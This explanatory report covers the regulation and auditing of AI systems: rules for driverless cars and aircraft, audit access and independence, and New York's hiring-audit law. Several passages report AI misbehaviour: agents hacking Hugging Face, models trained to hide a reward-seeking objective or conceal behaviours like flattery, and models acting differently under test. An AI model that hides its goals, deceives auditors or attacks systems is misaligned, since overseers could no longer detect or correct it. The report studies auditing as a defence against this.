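- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning procedures and responsibilities for safety from development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and external auditors examine it periodically.
- It submits a safety case for the driving system and its stated operating conditions.
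- It supports the case with simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. It also has to show that its simulator is credible, and the authority can demand more tests.
- After approval it monitors the vehicles, investigates dangerous events and reports them to the authority.

Authorities must receive prompt reports of critical occurrences, while broader trends go into periodic reports. The vehicles must also record safety data, which matter in disputes over crashes.

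None of these provisions sets a numerical safety target. The January draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system try to reduce the severity of collisions it cannot avoid. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Under draft guidance, manufacturers are to explain how they interpret this phrase, so the company seeking approval proposes its own standard, as applicants did in the Swiss certification scheme. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

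With a fixed list of track tests, companies would know exactly what to train for, and a car could pass twenty staged crossings but still fail to detect people carrying a sofa. An open standard reduces this problem but gives the authority a difficult job, because it has to judge a safety case of hundreds of pages from a company that knows far more about the system. Mutual recognition adds to the risk, since approval by one lenient authority could open the markets of all the others. If the UN text doesn't prevent this, countries will have to do so by comparing how they judge safety cases. A series of workshops for that purpose began in October.

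Governments are already finding gaps in the rules. In September the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessments have no matching requirement. In October Japan raised a harder problem with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. Older designs separate perception from planning, so an investigator can at least find out whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or detected the cyclist but planned the wrong response. Finding this out and reproducing the failure are both much more difficult with a single model. Japan proposed to work out whether such systems need their own requirements.

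A Dutch proposal would instead regulate AI in vehicles through an audited AI management system, without AI-specific product tests or new approval for every model update. Companies that update every few weeks would welcome this. But it has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, because a company can follow every procedure and still release an update that makes vehicles brake too late. The drafting group's agenda for the next phase includes updates and end-to-end systems, with proposals due by January 2029.

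British officials have also examined whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. That would avoid repeating the assessment for every car model that uses the system. But it would split responsibility between two firms, and the supplier might withhold information that the carmaker needs.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers do not need federal approval before selling a car. They certify that the car meets the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls once it is on the road. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not whether software can drive, so a company whose driverless car meets them does not have to give the federal government evidence that the car drives safely. States can add conditions,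 and California requires permits.

This system works tolerably well for parts that anyone can test. If a manufacturer falsely certifies its brakes, NHTSA can buy the car and measure the stopping distance. But a federal standard must be specific and objective, and nobody has devised a test of good driving that meets those requirements. A safety case is better suited to assessing driving, although it fits less well into the legal system. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and asked for a review by the agency or outside experts.

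The American vote in Geneva changes little for now. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that countries in the 1998 treaty are expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a global regulation, or to explain in writing why they cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. On 31 July NHTSA began collecting comments, due by July 2027, for new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. American companies may therefore get official advice on how to write a safety case without being required to show it to anyone.

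Federal oversight relies heavily on crash reports, which companies have had to file since 2021. NHTSA is renewing this requirement in a lighter form that it says focuses on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven as well, because crash rates can't be calculated without them. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which lets researchers compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, but companies with worse records have less reason to do the same.

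### Learning assurance for aircraft

In late 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, and consulted on them for three months. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation, including those on aircrew, air traffic control, drones and aerodromes. Until such rules apply, a manufacturer that wants to put a trained neural network into an aircraft has to agree special conditions with EASA case by case.

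The central idea is learning assurance, which EASA developed in earlier guidance as a substitute for tracing code. For a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera picture, the developer first describes the operating conditions, including the kinds of runway, approach angles, weather and light. The developer then derives requirements for the data from these conditions, such as how many pictures must show snow or a low sun. Next, the developer must show that the pictures cover the conditions and represent them fairly, that the labels are correct, and that the test pictures are independent of the training pictures. If the same runway appears in both sets, the network may score well because it has memorized that runway.

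After training, the developer tests the network on images it has not seen and on images degraded by, for example, glare or a dirty lens. It repeats the checks once the network runs on the aircraft's own computer, because compressing a network to fit can change its outputs. An examiner can then trace each operating condition to the data and on to a test result, which restores some of what DO-178C provided. This tracing doesn't help with conditions that nobody listed. The earlier guidance also requires the network to stay frozen after approval, so a developer that wants to retrain it has to produce new evidence.

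Testing alone cannot show that an aircraft's most critical functions are safe enough. On large airliners, a catastrophic failure must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula used for cars, demonstrating this through observation would take three billion hours without a failure. Designers therefore have to limit what the network can do, for instance by comparing its runway position with satellite navigation and disconnecting it when the two disagree. EASA's framework treats such risk mitigation as a separate building block from assurance of the AI itself.

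How much the developer has to show also depends on how people and software divide the work. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers two levels. At Level 1, the AI assists, for instance by marking other aircraft on a display, and the pilot decides. Level 2 is human–AI teaming, which the earlier guidance divides into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system carries out tasks the pilot assigns. In collaboration, the pilot and system share a goal and can reassign tasks during the flight, so the system needs ways to communicate its intentions. The proposal excludes Level 3, advanced automation with little or no human supervision. EASA has started with aircraft that still have a pilot, whereas the UN rules already cover driverless cars.

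A pilot can supervise the landing aid only if she can tell when to distrust it. In its guidance, EASA asks for explanations that are understandable, relevant and timed to the task. A list of influential pixels would be useless to her a few seconds before touchdown. She could decide whether to abort the landing if the display outlined the detected runway on the camera picture and warned her that glare had taken the system outside its approved conditions. More detail might slow her down, and she might stop checking the system if the display always showed high confidence.

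Investigators have months to work and need much more information than a pilot does in flight. To find out why the aid placed the runway 40 metres too far left, they need the camera pictures, the network's outputs, the exact software version and a record of what the pilot saw. The guidance therefore sets separate requirements for explanation in the cockpit and explanation after a flight, and the developer has to decide, before the aircraft carries passengers, what data to record.

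## What an auditor examines, and with what access and independence

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. They came from METR and Redwood Research, two American non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that no other outsiders had investigated the attack by late November. The inquiry was much narrower than a full audit, but OpenAI and the researchers had to settle the same matters as any firm and its auditor.

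### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, meaning what the auditor will examine and what is off limits. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the attack. According to Redwood Research, this scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how badly the attack compromised security, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. Readers therefore can't learn from the answers whether OpenAI has done enough to prevent a repeat.

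The scope also determines whether the auditor examines a model, a deployed system or an organisation. For a hiring tool, an audit of the model would test the scores it gives to CVs. An audit of the deployed system would also cover the software that extracts text from each CV, the employer's cut-off score, and the recruiter who can overrule the result. Because of these other parts, two employers can use the same model and reject very different people. An audit of the organisation would ask who may change the cut-off, who reads complaints from applicants, and what happened the last time someone raised a problem.

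*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should cover the whole organisation. An auditor who examines only a company's public chatbot may correctly find it well controlled but miss a riskier internal model, as in the Medicare case. A company may also protect its public interface well but store its model weights, the numerical settings that make up the model, where a thief can copy them. Some of the paper's more than forty authors work for groups that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits.

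The auditor also needs criteria for deciding whether a system passes. Suppose again that a hiring tool may wrongly reject at most 3% of qualified applicants. The auditor tries it on 2,000 qualified people and it rejects 40, or 2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate probably lies between 1.5% and 2.7%, so the tool passes. But the 40 include 12 of the 100 people in the sample who have foreign driving licences, and the true rate for that group probably lies between 7% and 20%. Whether the tool fails depends on whether the 3% limit applies to each group or only to applicants as a whole. If nobody settled this before the test, the firm has an incentive to argue for the interpretation that lets its tool pass.

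Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own questions, measurements and thresholds instead of just repeating the company's tests, and to write them down before seeing any results. They acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer criteria for a broader range of systems. They wrote interview questions for managers, developers, users and the people a system affects, and a rubric of good practice for each stage from the first idea to monitoring. They call their approach assurance rather than auditing because they think audits focus on outcomes after release and on finding fault. They tried the method on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. This is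 early evidence that people can use the method, though as with ISO/IEC 42001, good processes don't guarantee a good system.

Once the criteria are set, the firm grants access and the auditor runs tests, reads documents and interviews staff. At OpenAI, the researchers could question staff and request data, but they could not query the main model involved in the attack. The auditor then compares the evidence with the criteria and drafts findings. Brundage and colleagues think that if a firm withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the firm.

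The firm normally gets a chance to correct mistakes before publication. This is fair, since an outsider who has spent a few days with an unfamiliar system will get some things wrong. But a firm can also use this chance to soften the conclusions. Redwood Research reports that the researchers made corrections after feedback from OpenAI and edited the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They disclosed this, but readers can't judge how much the emphasis changed without seeing the draft. Brundage and colleagues suggest documenting the firm's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record.

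The report should state the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, and the auditor's conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Under the same proposal, the company's board gets the full text, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report.

In the follow-up, the auditor or a successor checks whether the firm fixed the problems the audit found. Testers who break into computer networks at the owner's request often report a weakness, wait for the repair and then attack again. The OpenAI inquiry had no follow-up because the company's planned repairs were out of scope.

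### What each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude

Outsiders usually get the least access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as a regulator who arrives after an incident and can see only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour. The model's owner normally has white-box access, which also includes the internals. However, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appears in a company's controlled tests.

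| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and study the outputs | That certain failures exist, and how common they are on inputs like those tested | Rare failures, and the causes of the failures found |
| Model internals | Calculate which inputs would make the model fail, read its internal activity, and retrain a copy | How the model withstands a much stronger search, and whether it has abilities that its safety training merely hid | Where the behaviour came from, and how the firm uses the model |
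| Training data | Search the material the model learned from | Whether the data contain illegal, biased or copyrighted material or the answers to tests, and where a behaviour may have come from | What the model actually learned from the data |
| Documents and staff | Compare policies with internal test results, decisions and interviews | Whether the firm followed its own rules, and who knew about a problem | How the model behaves, and anything that people neither recorded nor mentioned |

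*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that in every audit, the auditor needs at least the ability to query the system, because queries yield concrete evidence about that particular system. Documents alone could describe the system differently from how it works in practice.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the best-known case for giving auditors more than query access. They argue that queries can reveal a failure but cannot establish that there are none. If one input in 100,000 makes a model behave dangerously, an auditor who sends 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90). With access to the model's internals, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards failure, and follow them until the model fails. An auditor limited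 to queries has to approximate this search by trial and error.

An auditor who can only send queries also can't tell which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to help build a weapon, the model itself may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. The difference matters because anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter. An auditor with direct access to the model can test it without the filter, and can retrain a copy on a few harmful examples to see whether the dangerous ability comes back.

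Examining a model's internals can sometimes also give stronger evidence that it lacks a given behavior. Casper and colleagues consider a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If its internal activity contains no trace of whether a user is conservative or liberal, it cannot tailor its answers to that difference, and this is better evidence than any number of harmless sample conversations. But it is hard to show that there is no trace, because an auditor's method may fail to find one that exists.

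mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, rejects most of this. She argues that an auditor's job is to establish whether a system harms people, and that finding out why is a job for the engineers who fix it. Her audits use all the historical data she can get, so she sees how the system treated actual people and doesn't have to guess which inputs matter.

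O'Neil is largely right about a hiring tool that I.T. departments have already deployed, because the decisions are on record and a biased rejection rate is harmful whatever caused it. Her method works less well for rare disasters, because the historical data it needs may not exist until a disaster has happened. Auditors also need the firm's records of past decisions, not just permission to query the system. These records are usually confidential, so someone has to make the firm hand them over.

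The best-known experiment on the question is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, a group led from Anthropic. They trained a language model to do whatever the software that scored its answers during training would reward, even where users would not want it, and not to reveal this aim. The training material included invented documents describing what the software supposedly rewarded, such as chocolate in recipes. Four teams that knew none of this then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

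Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send queries, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but only one team was restricted, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The researchers themselves found that a model may reveal parts of its training if someone makes it write the user's side of a conversation. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but many public chat interfaces don't permit it.

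Some of the same researchers tested the question on a larger scale in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and trained the models not to confess. They replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without any access to internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text.

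Tools that read a model's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. The agent often failed to understand useful evidence it had, or followed a false lead. So current tools for reading internals help an automated auditor less than the 2025 experiment might suggest. A stronger agent might do better, though, and none of the agents could search the training data, as the successful human teams could.

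Goyal and colleagues varied access, the number of queries and the auditor's computing capacity separately, and found that the best combination depends on the audit's goal. More queries helped much more than access to internals in measuring how differently a model treats two groups, because the difference lies in the outputs. But access was decisive when the auditor had to detect a developer who passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess, however many queries they made.

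Access to one layer of a language model's internal activity improved lie detection slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in data. An auditor with 100 conversations and one internal layer scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no internal access (guessing would score 0.5). With 3,000 conversations and one layer, the score rose to 0.98, but adding deeper layers made almost no difference. When the lies were of a kind the detector had not seen in training, an auditor with full access and the most data still scored only 0.67 on average. A firm and an auditor could therefore sometimes substitute more queries for internal access, but neither would help much against an unfamiliar kind of deception. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, whatever access the auditor has.

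### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion even though one relies much more on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so a high-level audit could also establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

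| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasibility as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, with queries and selected documents | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000–600,000 | A few audits already done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, internal records and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
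| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult, perhaps possible in early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several separate teams, including tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible, perhaps possible in late 2027 |

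AAL-1 audits were the best that existed when the proposal appeared. One of the first was METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. At this level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion would not establish what a more skilled tester would find, or whether the company has other systems it didn't mention.

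At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but a company that secretly trained another model could still pass. To rule that out, an AAL-3 auditor would check how the company used its computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and the disclosed projects used 70, the company would have to explain the other 30. AAL-4 also covers the possibility that the company has tampered with the records or the chips. It is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word.

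Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The six days and seven questions at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that even leading companies don't yet routinely offer AAL-2 access.

They also want findings to expire. An auditor would list the conditions on which a finding depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one changed materially, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed it. For example, a finding that an agent cannot leak customer records may hold while the agent can only read a database, but no longer hold once the company allows it to send email.

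Under this scheme, auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor changes in settings and behaviour. The scheme's weak point is that a finding is void once the system changes "materially", and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a threshold. If every small update counts, companies that update weekly will never have a valid finding, but if only large updates count, many small ones can add up to a different system while the old finding still stands.

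### Who pays the auditor

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence by who controls the auditor. Self-review is the lowest grade. Review by a second team under the same managers is slightly better, and review by a separate organisation that the examined firm pays is better still. The highest grade requires an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the firm and has enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms are in the middle, and the firm pays for them.

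The best evidence on how much auditor independence matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, run with the state regulator. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

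Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did in the repeat measurements. Many false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The more honest audits also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

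The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from payment and how much from the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements would also be harder to copy in AI auditing. A second technician can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent auditors may reasonably test an AI agent in different ways and get different results. Still, an auditor who needs the client's next contract is tempted to be lenient in both industries, and in AI an outsider would find it harder to prove that a report was too lenient.

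Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on the result, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They say lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine, and no client should supply a material part of an audit firm's revenue. The usual threshold in other professions is 10% or 15%, but this may be too strict for a market with so few frontier developers. Because an auditor paid a fixed fee can still fear losing the client, they also call for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

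METR and Redwood Research took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, but they still depended on the company for access to its offices, staff and models. Investigators who want to return have a reason to stay on good terms with the company they investigate. Enforceable access rights would address this, but voluntary arrangements don't provide them. Laws in New York City, California and the European Union already require some audits or related assessments.

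In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports two objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, shares this concern and also distrusts Anthropic's proposed right to redact sensitive information. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but the company would decide what counts as sensitive.

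Chiodo nevertheless thinks auditors most need access to people, because a million documents won't help someone who doesn't know where to look. Rotating evaluators between companies might reduce the problem of friendships, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

When the auditor is itself an AI system, it can lack independence even if nobody pays it. An AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to share its blind spots. If the system misses a fault with probability p and the auditor with probability q, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss it with probability

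pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second check is much less useful than it appears. A firm can reduce the overlap by choosing an AI auditor built on a different model, although models trained on similar data may still share some weaknesses.

### Why developers limit access

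AI companies have good reasons to limit what auditors can access. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights gets the product of an enormous investment and can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a leak could harm the public as well as the company. Training data may contain personal information, and internal test results may include instructions for making weapons. Competitors may also share an auditor, who could unintentionally pass ideas between them.

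Even limited access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary queries to extract training data and train cheaper imitations of a model. Partial access to internals may reveal more than a developer intended. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, so an auditor who sees enough inputs and results can solve for the weights, much as a shopper with enough receipts can work out the price of each item.

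These are arguments for controlling access rather than refusing it. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection:

- The auditor can submit tests that run on the company's own servers and return only the results. To develop the tests, the auditor can first work on a mock version of the model.
- The auditor can work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, where the secrets are at least as sensitive.
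- Contracts and professional rules can make an auditor liable for leaks, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

None of these arrangements is ready for every audit. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Companies also worry about the cost. A million dollars is a minor expense for a leading developer but could be prohibitive for a small maker of hiring software, which would also have to take engineers off other work to assist the auditor. For such a company, the cheaper black-box audit may be the sensible choice, particularly if the main concern is unequal treatment, where extra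 queries are more useful than access to the model's internals.

### How many auditors there are

Nobody has a reliable count of qualified AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues ask companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund a count, with regular public reports on how much auditing the field can do and how well. They describe the pool of technical experts as small, and many hold shares in the companies they might examine. The same few organisations tend to receive privileged access to frontier models.

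An audit also needs more than one kind of expert. Chiodo argues that the audit team should match the development team role for role, because outsiders cannot properly examine work that none of them knows how to do. For a frontier developer, this might mean specialists in training, computer security, biology and corporate governance. Few organisations employ all of them, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. They suggest training academic researchers, who have many of the skills and would benefit from the extra income.

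Counting qualified auditors would first require an agreed definition of "qualified", and frontier AI auditing has no professional licence comparable to an accountant's. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched an AI auditing credential in 2025, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, but neither establishes that someone can find a hidden objective in a language model.

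Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in tiers, with a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Such a body would make it easier to assign auditors at random, as in Gujarat, because random assignment requires a list of auditors who are all competent.

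## What mandatory audit laws require and what they have produced

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

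### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 30 of 150 women (20%). The impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.67. At the men's rate, 45 women would have advanced instead of 30. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 30 samples.

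American regulators often compare such ratios with 0.8. Under their "four-fifths rule", a lower ratio is generally evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group, although the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law calls this a rule of thumb and not a legal test. The tool in the example, at 0.67, falls below that level. But as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The employer has to publish the ratio and repeat the audit within a year if it keeps using the tool, but it does not have to fix the tool, stop using it or explain the gap. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a rejected woman could cite the published ratio in a lawsuit.

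The ratio can also make a hiring process look fairer than it is. Some tools score each candidate and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half the men and half the women do, the ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth of candidates could still interview almost entirely men.

The ratios are also uncertain because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 39 of 150 women, which gives a ratio of 0.87, above the 0.8 threshold. It also rejects 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.65. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for tools in the published audits could often fall below 0.8 after accounting for applicants with missing data.

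The law gives little detail on how to produce the required figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave the auditor, or a future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may use data pooled from many employers that use the same product, and a pooled ratio of 0.9 can hide a ratio of 0.6 at one of them. The required figures also cover only sex and race, so an audit can omit age and disability.

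### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job seeker's position by having 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, which took hundreds of hours, had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The city kept no public collection of audits. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the researchers could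 verify their data from it.

The published results were mostly favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% exceeded 0.8. This could mean that the tools treat people fairly or that employers with bad results did not publish them, and nobody can tell which from the published audits alone. The law has given researchers figures that they could not get before, and they have used them to find faults in the audits. It has done much less for applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the student study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

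### Employers decide whether the law covers them

An employer without an audit may still be complying with Local Law 144, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the three situations that meet this test under the city's rules: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

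If an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and an interview and a work sample 30% each, the law applies because the score has the largest weight. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 33% and raises the interview's to 37%, the law no longer applies, though almost the same people will get the jobs. Few employers write down such weights. A manager who reads every application but nearly always follows the tool's ranking can say that she makes the decisions herself.

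The employer makes this judgement alone and doesn't have to file it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion". As a result, when an employer has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

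According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the drafters narrowed the law's scope late in the process. Gerchick and colleagues cite research attributing the narrow definition to industry lobbying. One argument for narrowing the law was that a very broad version would have required an audit of every spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience. But whether the narrower law applies depends on how managers use a tool, which is much harder for an outsider to observe than whether they have one.

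Employers also have an incentive not to publish, because a ratio of 0.67 would give rejected applicants evidence against them. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but only if the city investigates.

### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

The city rarely investigated. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for the law. The Comptroller judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general hotline, and that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was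 told to take the complaint to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. The department had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise. Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits, so the review could not identify employers that had published nothing.

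The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. But candidates who never receive a notice usually don't know that a tool rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain. As a result, the employers that violate the law most are the least likely to attract complaints.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadlines and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to search for violations nobody had reported, to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The law does not itself close the gap in coverage, though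 the study may inform later changes.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

Companies have much less say over whether the European Union's Digital Services Act covers them. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each designated company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The Act covers the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, although the American law firm Cooley notes, in comparing it with newer audit laws, that it is not specific to AI.

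For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Some duties, such as keeping a searchable archive of advertisements, are easy to check, but others are much vaguer. For example, platforms must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and to children, but the Act doesn't specify how large a reduction is enough. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can reject these benchmarks but has few official ones to use instead.

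In other respects the auditor's position is stronger than in New York. The platform must provide relevant data, open its premises and answer questions. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and nobody can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Anyone who sold the platform related services in the previous year is also barred from auditing it.

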